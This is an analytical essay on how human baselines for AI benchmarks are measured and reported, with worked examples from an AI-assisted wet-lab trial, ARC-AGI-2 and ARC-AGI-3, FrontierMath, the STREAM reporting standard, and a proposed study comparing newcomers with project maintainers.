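Other features of the trial could mean that real uplift is larger or smaller than measured. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so completing the tasks falls well short of completing a whole project alone. But participants could work only during sessions over eight weeks, and they had none of the specialised biology tools that developers have since built on general models.

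Specialists turned out to be poor judges of how novices would do. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast the trial's main result:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

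Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, and most presumably have no background in virology. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the difference could be partly luck, but people who have done something for years may well forget how hard it was at first. A developer who asks virologists whether a model's advice would be enough for a beginner may get a much too confident answer.

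After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts imply slow improvement and could easily be too low if wrong advice was the main obstacle. No repeat with 2026 models seems to have been published.

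## ARC-AGI and FrontierMath: human scores from first-time solvers and mixed teams

The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that require almost no prior knowledge, so neither a degree nor experience of a particular project should help much. Even so, human scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, range from about 53% to 100%, depending on how one combines people's answers. Google's Gemini Deep Think has scored 85%, which is well above or well below the human level depending on which of those scores one uses. Human scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, have a similar range, and they also depend on which people take the test.

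### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the tests, tried out candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

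The foundation kept a puzzle for evaluating AI only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. For puzzles with several test grids, solving one was enough at this stage. On average, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle, according to ARC Prize. The human panel's score of 100% is the share of the remaining puzzles that passed this check, so it could not have been lower.

The lower figures are averages. *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (Johnivan, 2025) reported a human average of 60% when the test came out. A later forum analysis covered only the 120 "semi-private" puzzles that the foundation uses to score AI companies' models. It found from a chart in the paper that about 4.8 people had solved each puzzle, which is 53% if nine people tried it and 48% if ten did. Chollet and colleagues give 62% for all the test grids people attempted, including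 those from rejected puzzles, and 75% when they average by puzzle. The forum analysis attributes the 75% to the large training set, whose puzzles are easier.

An invented example with five people and five puzzles shows how one set of answers can produce all these kinds of figure. Puzzles 1 and 2 are for training, and puzzles 3 to 5 are for evaluating AI.

| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 | Puzzle 5 | Score |
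|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | 80% |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| Cleo | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | 60% |
| Dev | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | 40% |
| Eve | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | 40% |
| Number of solvers | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | |

Each puzzle has at least two solvers, so the panel scores 100%. The average person scores 60%, and the best individuals score 80%. On the three evaluation puzzles alone, 8 of the 15 answers are right, or 53%.

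Data Phoenix described the result as "High-scoring humans have achieved 100% accuracy", which suggests that some people solved every puzzle. But participants attempted an average of about 33 test grids each from a pool of 1,848, so it is unlikely that anyone saw a whole evaluation set.

A panel's score also depends on its size. If everyone had an even chance of solving a puzzle, at least two people out of ten would solve it 99% of the time, but both members of a two-person panel would solve it only 25% of the time. Even a puzzle that just one person in nine can solve has about a 31% chance of being solved by at least two people on a panel of ten. ARC Prize (2025) says the two-attempt rule matches the rule for AI, which is true for each person, but a panel of ten has up to 20 attempts at a puzzle, compared with two for an AI system.

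The published figures also make it hard to compare ARC-AGI-2 with ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* found that internet workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, which people generally find easier than the private ones. ARC-AGI-2's puzzles take people about 300 seconds, compared with about 30 for ARC-AGI-1's, but comparing an individual's 98% on the first version with a panel's 100% on the second would suggest that the puzzles had become slightly easier.

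### Pay that rewarded skipping hard puzzles

Participants received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Suppose a participant has an 80% chance of solving an easy puzzle in two minutes and a 50% chance of solving a hard one in ten. Easy puzzles earn her an average of $2 a minute and hard ones 25 cents, so she earns the most by skipping the hard ones and looking for more easy ones.

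Chollet and colleagues counted looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt. A person who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on therefore lowered the human average, though not the panel's score. The 53% and 60% figures are probably too low for people who try their best at every puzzle, so an AI system that scores higher may not outperform a patient person.

Specialist training seems to matter little, since participants' occupations and self-reported experience with programming, mathematics and puzzles had no clear relationship with their results. Readers will underestimate AI if they take 100% as the ordinary human score and may overestimate it if they take 53%, even though both figures come from the same people.

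### First-time players on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The test measures how efficiently a player learns, so the score depends on how many actions the player takes as well as on whether they finish the game.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports tests with 486 members of the public. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the middle person as the human baseline. With an even number of people, it uses the less efficient of the middle two. If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the system's score for the level is

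(h/a)²

with an upper limit of 1.15. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

Because the baseline leaves out everyone who didn't complete the level, the average person doesn't score 100%. Suppose five people try a level. Three complete it, in 10, 20 and 40 actions, and two give up. The baseline is 20 actions, so the five score 115%, 100%, 25%, 0% and 0%, an average of 48%.

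That is what OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates for the average human tester on the 25 public games. The estimate is plausible, since only 145 of the 342 plays (42%) recorded in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reached the end of the game. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The effect is to make AI look weaker, as with METR's practice of leaving out failed human attempts.

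momom2, a forum critic, calls the contrast at launch between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. The complaint about the 100% is fair, because it describes the games and not the average player. But the gap itself was real. The best model scored 0.5% at launch, roughly a hundredth of the average tester's estimated score, although the model was playing harder games.

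The foundation also chooses which finisher sets the baseline. It used the second-best person on each level until April 2026, when it switched to the middle one. ARC Prize explains that on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to reach. The change added only about half a percentage point to scores at the time, but it matters more for a system close to the human level. If the second-best person took 10 actions and the middle person took 15, the score of a system that took 15 would rise from 44% to 100%.

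### What practised players would change

Newcomers are the right comparison for a test of learning. Someone who already knows a game has nothing to learn, so her actions show how well she carries out a plan. The foundation therefore distinguishes the best first attempts from an "optimal playthrough" by a player who knows the rules, and attributes the difference to exploration.

Suppose a level takes a newcomer 20 actions and a practised player 8. An AI system that has never seen the level and takes 20 actions scores 100% against the newcomer but 16% against the practised player. The lower score would penalise the system for exploring, which the practised player no longer has to do. If the system could practise too, the comparison would be even, but it would measure skill at a familiar game.

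*VISTA* (2026), which tests a way of helping AI models reason about what they see, applies the same principle to another set of games. Two computer science graduate students, one of them a novice, had played those games, and *VISTA* uses the novice's results to represent first-time play.

The AI system must also be new to the task, or the comparison will overstate how well it learns. Developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the puzzles to the right colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. ARC-AGI-3's designers keep 110 of its 135 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. Many of the human players have presumably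 played other video games, so they aren't complete newcomers either, but the designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing games.

### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of harness

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, but the highest scores depend on the harness. This is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. In July, OpenAI found that these two features tripled the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

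| Model and games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Astra figures are the best score in each harness and come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses and so exaggerated the improvement.

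The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because every company's model plays under the same conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers have no access to the software behind the 99.9%. But the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from the previous move. In a further experiment, Astra wrote its own programs to solve the games. ARC Prize treats this as a different kind of test, because the testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter.

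In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's announcement that this was "effectively reaching human parity". Parity here means matching the median person among those who completed each level, so the term understates Astra's lead over the average person who came to the testing centre. Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is probably also above the average person's score, which OpenAI estimated at 48% on the easier public games. Neither test compared Astra with people who had practised the same games, and ARC Prize doesn't claim Astra has general human-level intelligence.

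### FrontierMath's mixed teams

Unlike the ARC-AGI tests, FrontierMath requires extensive knowledge. Its problems range from advanced undergraduate work to questions that challenge Fields Medal winners. In 2025, Epoch AI, which released the benchmark, invited about 40 outstanding undergraduates and subject experts to a competition at MIT. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on the benchmark, tried the same problems.

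| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| Any of the eight teams | 8 | about 35% |

The teams' scores ranged from 13% to 26%. o4-mini solved about half a problem more than the average team and one problem fewer than the best team, so both results were close to a tie. If Epoch AI had used the best human result as its baseline, as TasteVal does, o4-mini would have scored below it.

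Sixteen of the problems came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had specialists in all four. A number theorist may be close to a novice on a research-level problem in topology. Suppose each area has four problems, and a team solves half the problems in areas where it has a specialist and none elsewhere. A team with specialists in two areas would solve 4 of the 16, while a team with specialists in all four would solve 8 if it had enough time. The average of 19% therefore understates what a team with the right expertise could do.

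Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it fills these gaps, but it also gives the humans eight tries to o4-mini's one. If eight equally knowledgeable teams each had an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, at least one would solve it 83% of the time. The real teams' results overlapped much more than that. They gave about 35 correct answers in total, but to only eight different problems, so each of those problems was solved by more than four teams on average. No team solved the other 15. Luck in repeated tries therefore probably inflated the combined score of 35% much less than it could have, but that score still took 36 hours of team effort.

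Epoch AI estimated human performance on these problems at about 20–30%, between the two figures. It then adjusted for the competition's larger share of research-level problems (70%, compared with 40% in the full benchmark), which raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. The same adjustment gives o4-mini about 37%, but the model scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI's suggested human baseline of 30–50% could therefore be much too high, at least for the people who took part.

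The competition's format may have kept the teams from solving more problems. Survey respondents spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each, so people might well have solved more with another day. The competition also awarded two points for an advanced problem and one for a general problem, plus an extra point for each area in which a team solved at least one problem. Teams therefore had reason to skip an easier problem to work on a harder one, which could lower the percentage they solved.

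Newer models have surpassed o4-mini's 22%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems. The 2025 competition used problems only from Tiers 1 to 3, so it produced no human score to compare with Astra's.

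## Methods proposed for a fairer human comparison

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found most of the comparisons not very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, or gave people and AI systems tasks that differed in ways a reader wouldn't notice. The paper provides a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline. Its recommendations come from psychology, economics and political science, which have long had to measure differences between groups of people.

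One recommendation is to state whom the baseline represents. "Above human average" means little unless evaluators define the humans' level of expertise, and recruiting from a single laboratory or network can bias the sample. Another is to calculate in advance how many people the study needs. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study needs about 18 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between their average and an AI system's score, and about 71 people for a 5-point difference. ABC-Bench, the biology test with some of the most carefully vetted human participants, had 9 to 13 people per task.

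Wei and colleagues also want equal conditions, including enough time and a good reason to try hard. Researchers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on the distinction between performance and competence. A low score may come from how the test was run rather than from a lack of ability, for people as much as for machines.

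Cowley and colleagues also recommend that researchers try the test on a few people first, vary the order of the tasks, report how much people's results differ, and keep members of the research team out of the sample. The last rule is hard to follow in a study of insiders, because the people who know a project best are often the researchers' colleagues, as METR's maintainers were.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

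*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, turns similar advice into items that an outsider can check. Five of its 28 criteria concern baselines. To meet the minimum, a developer must give the number of people, their qualifications and fields of expertise, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how it recruited and motivated them, how uncertain the human score is, and how the human test differed from the AI test, for example if people answered only the questions in their own field. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison.

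Naming the experts' fields matters because "expert" can refer to people with very different specialities. STREAM's sample text describes 15 invented experts, including six microbiologists and two virologists, who average 62%. The microbiologists average 71.2% on questions in their speciality and 58.3% on another topic. An AI system that scored 65% on every topic would beat the group's average but score below the microbiologists in their speciality. The sample text gives a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3% for the group's average, and halving its width would take about 60 experts.

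STREAM grades the reporting of a baseline rather than its quality, so a developer could get full credit for honestly describing a weak baseline. The standard also covers skill better than context, since developers are asked to report people's degrees, fields and years of work, but not whether they had done this kind of task before. That would have been useful to know about the biologists who programmed ABC-Bench's laboratory robot.

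In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also helped to write STREAM, applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three.

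Their correction has a flaw of its own, which they disclose. On the virology test, the experts had to pick out every correct statement, while Gemini had to choose a single answer, which is much easier. OpenAI's o1 shows how much this can matter. It scored 59% on the single-answer version and 35% on the harder one, where specialists scored 22%. On the harder version o1 leads the specialists by 13 points, but setting its single-answer score beside theirs makes the lead 37 points. (The two versions also had slightly different questions.)

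### Remedies and what they cost

Reporting rules help readers judge a comparison after somebody has made it. Other remedies change the comparison itself.

| Remedy | What it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State skill and context separately | Readers imagine insiders when evaluators tested newcomers | Almost none |
| Test several groups on the same tasks | Nobody knows how much skill and context matter | Many more attempts, and scarce insiders |
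| Give baseliners time to prepare | Orientation counts as part of the task | Pay for the preparation |
| Give the AI the insider's context | The AI fails for lack of information | Collecting and securing private records |
| Pay people to finish | People give up early | Larger bonuses |
| Include failed attempts in the statistics | Human times describe only those who succeeded | Assumptions about why people failed |
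| Publish results under several time ratios | Newcomers' hours pass for everyone's hours | A wide range of answers |

The first method is to state with each result that the human times come from people new to the task. This takes so little effort that there is little excuse for omitting it. METR already does it, but journalists tend to drop the comparison with a new hire when they summarise the result. They might be more likely to keep a short label such as "twelve newcomer-hours", which would fit in a headline, but it wouldn't show how many hours an insider needs.

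A fairer human comparison requires testing more than one group. Novices are suitable for a study about untrained people, but they would fail most professional software tasks. For those tasks, the useful groups to compare are professionals who are new to the project and experts who know it well. This method requires an existing project, because nobody has prior experience with a newly written puzzle.

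Preparation is a partial substitute for insiders. TasteVal's experts, for instance, had 4 to 16 paid hours of reading before they started. Evaluators should report the preparation time separately, because how much it matters depends on how many tasks a person goes on to do. If preparing takes *P* hours and each task then takes *t* hours, the average time per task over *N* tasks is

t + P/N

Suppose 40 hours of preparation cut a job from nine hours to three. Including preparation, one job would take 43 hours, while a hundred would average 3.4 hours each. By the seventh job, the preparation would have saved more time than it took. But nobody can learn in a week of reading what a maintainer has learned in five years.

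Evaluators can also give the agent the information that the project's staff have, as Albanie suggests. This includes future plans, transcripts of meetings, records of earlier work on the same server and the code of every library that the project uses. Evaluators would have to check these records, because a chat thread in which a maintainer describes the fix would give away the answer. They should include only records from before anyone began discussing the problem, and run the agent both with and without them. The difference in performance would show how much the agent gains from context, which Albanie's forecast depends on.

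One way to make the comparison fairer is to pay people enough to keep working on hard tasks. Epoch AI points out that METR's payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or moving on to a task with better prospects. Suppose an engineer earns $80 an hour on a task she is stuck on, could earn $120 an hour on other tasks, and has a 10% chance of finishing within the next hour. Staying costs her $40, so a completion bonus has to exceed roughly $400 to keep her there. If her chance is 2%, the bonus has to exceed $2,000. A large bonus also encourages people to submit work that barely passes, so someone has to review it. It would be cheaper to assign each person a fixed list of tasks, so that they have nothing better to move on to.

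### What failed attempts can show

Survival analysis can include failed attempts when estimating how long a task takes people, but it has to assume what would have happened if they had kept going. Suppose 100 people start a task. Half have a 50% chance of finishing in any hour they work, and the other half lack some necessary knowledge and will never finish. In the first hour 25 of the 100 finish, in the second about 12 of the remaining 75, and in the third about 6 of the remaining 62. Nobody's chances have changed, but the hourly success rate falls from 25% to 17% to 10%, which could be mistaken for people getting tired.

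A similar confusion affects comparisons of how people and AI systems fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* discusses curves that Hamilton (2026) fitted to METR's data. In these curves, a shape parameter of 1 means a constant risk of failure, and a lower value means that the risk falls as the task goes on. The parameter was about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk stayed constant within each task, so these values do not by themselves show that people are better at recovering when a long task goes badly.

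Running the same task many times can separate the two explanations for an AI system. People remember what they did the first time, so a human baseline needs several people per task and a record of why each one stopped. An engineer who leaves for a family emergency after three hours has shown that the task takes her more than three hours. If she stops because she has never learned statistics, she should count as a failure in the success rate, and her three hours are poor evidence of how long the work takes. METR drops all failed human attempts, but with the causes on record, evaluators could keep the informative ones.

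### Publishing a range for insiders

Evaluators who can't afford to test insiders can still publish results under several assumed ratios of newcomers' time to insiders' time. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, measured in newcomers' time. METR measured ratios of 5 to 18 on its own repository, but those tasks were short, so 2 to 10 may be more sensible for a 12-hour job. Dividing 12 hours by those ratios gives 1.2 to 6 hours in insiders' time.

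Including the uncertainty in the original estimate, whose interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, widens the range for insiders to between 30 minutes and 33 hours. A manager could do little with a range that wide, so it is mainly a reason to measure the ratio.

### Scales graded by human expertise

Besides hours, AI ability can be measured on an expertise-graded scale, which places AI systems among groups of people, from average adults to the best in the world. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab built such a scale in 2026 using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but not the published index itself. Nguyen and Fithian observe that the index's values are hard to interpret because it isn't tied to any outside measure.

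Methods of this kind give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. In the standard form, the expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* describes how sharply the score rises with capability. Fitting the equation to many scores at once makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. The Policy Lab entered groups of people into the data as if they were models, using human scores from published studies:

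| Group of people | Capability | Comparable AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | – |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | – |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data, but newer models are now much stronger. The Policy Lab forecast that AI would reach the top tier in October 2027, with an interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

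All this assumes that one scale can order both people and models, and the Policy Lab's results show that it can't always. The groups fall into a neat order only when 8 of the 38 benchmarks are left out. With all 38, the average human ranks above the domain experts.

Two of the published scores show how this can happen. Nine people without special training averaged 84% on SimpleBench, a common-sense test that models found hard. Highly educated people working outside their own field scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Suppose the tests' difficulties for AI are 3 and 2, respectively, and *a* is 1. The equation then gives the first group a capability of 4.6 and the second 0.7. The second group didn't take SimpleBench but would presumably also do well on it. If they also scored about 84%, their capability would be about 4.6 based on SimpleBench and 0.7 based on GPQA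 Diamond, so no single number could describe them.

Removing the common-sense tests restores the expected order, but it also restricts the scale to technical questions, so the claim that AI has "passed the average human" then applies only to science and mathematics tests. One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts are all still employable. The Policy Lab itself warns that matching experts on a benchmark doesn't mean replacing them at work.

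Even on the technical tests, each tier is based on only two to four scores. The top tier consists of one player's result on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken, and a mathematics olympiad medallist's 90% on a set of competition problems. The medallist's score covers problems of every difficulty, but the scale uses it only for the hardest level, which probably places the tier too high. One of the generalists' scores comes from a single computer science student.

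Different groups of experts also get different scores. Two groups with the same label scored 81% and 70% on GPQA Diamond. If *a* is 1, those scores are 0.63 apart in capability, more than the gap between a single expert and a committee. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the forecast implies that capability rises by about 0.8 a year. An error of 0.63 in the position of the top tier would therefore move the forecast date by more than nine months in either direction. The published interval is only ten months from end to end, so it can't cover much error of this kind.

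The scale measures people's skill but not how well they know the context of a task. Its generalists include computer science students who used software they had never seen before, and its experts answered self-contained questions. An AI system at the "domain expert" level has therefore matched specialists who are new to the problem. To improve the scale, the Policy Lab wants scores from the same kinds of people across easy and hard tests, and it is working on a version with several scales instead of one.

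### A worked design with 20 repository tasks

A study of moderate size could measure skill and context separately on real work. Suppose five open-source projects each supply four new issues, which their maintainers expect to take about 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours. Nobody has yet discussed how to solve them. Ten people from each of three groups attempt the issues:

- Two maintainers from each project attempt all four of its issues.
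- Ten outside professionals attempt one issue of each length, each from a different project, so that they are always newcomers.
- Ten other outside professionals each spend 40 paid hours learning one project and then attempt its four issues.

The evaluators recruit the 20 outsiders together and assign them to the two groups at random, so any large difference between those groups should come from the week of preparation. The remaining difference between the prepared outsiders and the maintainers reflects both the maintainers' deeper knowledge and any difference in skill. The evaluators leave out novices because few would finish anything.

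Each issue gets six attempts by people and 12 by the AI system. In half of its attempts, the AI system has the project's records up to the day before the issue appeared. People work without AI, which may require extra pay because many developers in METR's follow-up trial no longer wanted to work that way.

The evaluators record working time excluding breaks, the time before the first change to the code, the reason for any failure, and how hard people say they tried. Another maintainer decides whether the project could merge each solution, without knowing who or what wrote it. Automated tests wouldn't be enough to decide this. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which covered agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large repositories, found that working code often couldn't be used as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

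The number of people matters more than one might expect. METR's March note found that individual times scatter around a task's true length with a standard deviation of 0.78 on a logarithmic scale. Assume that half of this variance comes from some people being consistently faster than others, and that the true time ratio varies between issues with a standard deviation of 0.5. If newcomers turn out to take six times as long as maintainers, 40 attempts per group give these intervals:

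| People per group | Issues per person | 95% interval for a measured ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2.6 to 14 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.4 to 11 |
| 20 | 2 | 3.7 to 9.6 |

With four people per group, one unusually slow contractor could distort the result. Ten per group is a reasonable compromise. The study would then probably detect a fall in the ratio from 8 on the shortest issues to 2 on the longest, but could easily miss a fall from 8 to 4.

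The study would support a sentence like this one, which uses invented results: "On 20 new issues from five open-source projects, maintainers would have merged 45% of the AI system's solutions, compared with 70% from skilled professionals new to the project, who took about six times as long as maintainers (95% interval 3.4 to 11), and 90% from the maintainers themselves."

A study of twenty tasks wouldn't support a claim that the system can do work that takes people a given number of hours. METR's time horizons are imprecise even with about 230 tasks, mainly because they depend on which tasks are in the suite, and an estimate from twenty would be far less precise. Researchers could instead use the study's ratio to convert horizons from a larger set of tasks into maintainers' hours.

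The results could also help evaluators decide whether to measure tasks by newcomers' or maintainers' times. Nguyen and Fithian plot each task's difficulty for AI against its human time, and recommend reading time horizons together with such plots. Evaluators could draw the plot once with each set of times. If AI difficulty followed one set much more closely, that set would be the better predictor of what AI can do, whichever set matters more to an employer.

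### Experts for tasks that last days or weeks

The main obstacle is the supply of experts. The study would need about 1,450 hours of human work, including 400 hours of preparation. This estimate assumes that newcomers take eight times as long as maintainers on the shortest issues, falling to twice as long on the longest, and that prepared outsiders take one and a half times as long. At $150 an hour, the work would cost about $217,000, and reviewing 360 solutions for 15 minutes each would add about $13,500. For comparison, Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours of human attempts for METR's entire original suite.

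Leaving out the prepared outsiders would roughly halve the bill.

Longer tasks would cost far more. If each issue took a maintainer a working month of 167 hours, the maintainers' 40 attempts would cost $1 million, and the newcomers' would cost $2 million even at a ratio of 2. Longer tasks would also be hard to staff, because few projects have two maintainers who can both spend a month on the same job when the project will use only one of the results.

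Evaluators can save money by timing people on only some of the tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark built by experts such as former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers, relies on its experts' estimates of how long tasks take. Other experts then did 96 of the tasks, a fifth of the total, from scratch, without having worked on them before. They took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70. (The paper reports an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%, but its two averages differ by 0.33 hours, or 24%.) If the other estimates are too high by the same proportion, the average for the whole benchmark falls from 1.82 hours to about 1.47. The exercise also revealed minor faults in 10% of the tasks. This method works well for tasks of an hour or two, but timing a fifth of a set of month-long tasks would still be very expensive.

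Estimates can be useful even for tasks that somebody has timed. METR's March note gives the standard deviation of an estimate as 1.05, compared with 0.78 for one timed attempt. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, an estimate contains about half as much information as a timed attempt. Combining the two would then put 80% of results within a factor of 2.2 of the true length, compared with 2.7 for the timed attempt alone. METR uses an estimate only when it has no valid time, so it could get somewhat more precision from data it already has.

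Evaluators can also time insiders on work they would be doing anyway, as METR did with its maintainers, and pay outsiders to repeat a sample of it. This avoids paying twice for the insiders' work, but gives only one insider time per task. If the tasks stay private, the human times can be reused to evaluate many later models, which spreads the cost. However, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, finds that only a small set of benchmarks report human completion times directly, and argues that the field needs more of these measurements, not just more benchmarks.

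For the longest jobs, it isn't clear what to time. METR points out in its January note that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes months involves other people. A baseliner on such a project would need a manager to answer questions and colleagues to review her work, and their hours would be part of the total time. Evaluators would also have to decide whether the AI system gets the same manager and how often it may ask for help.
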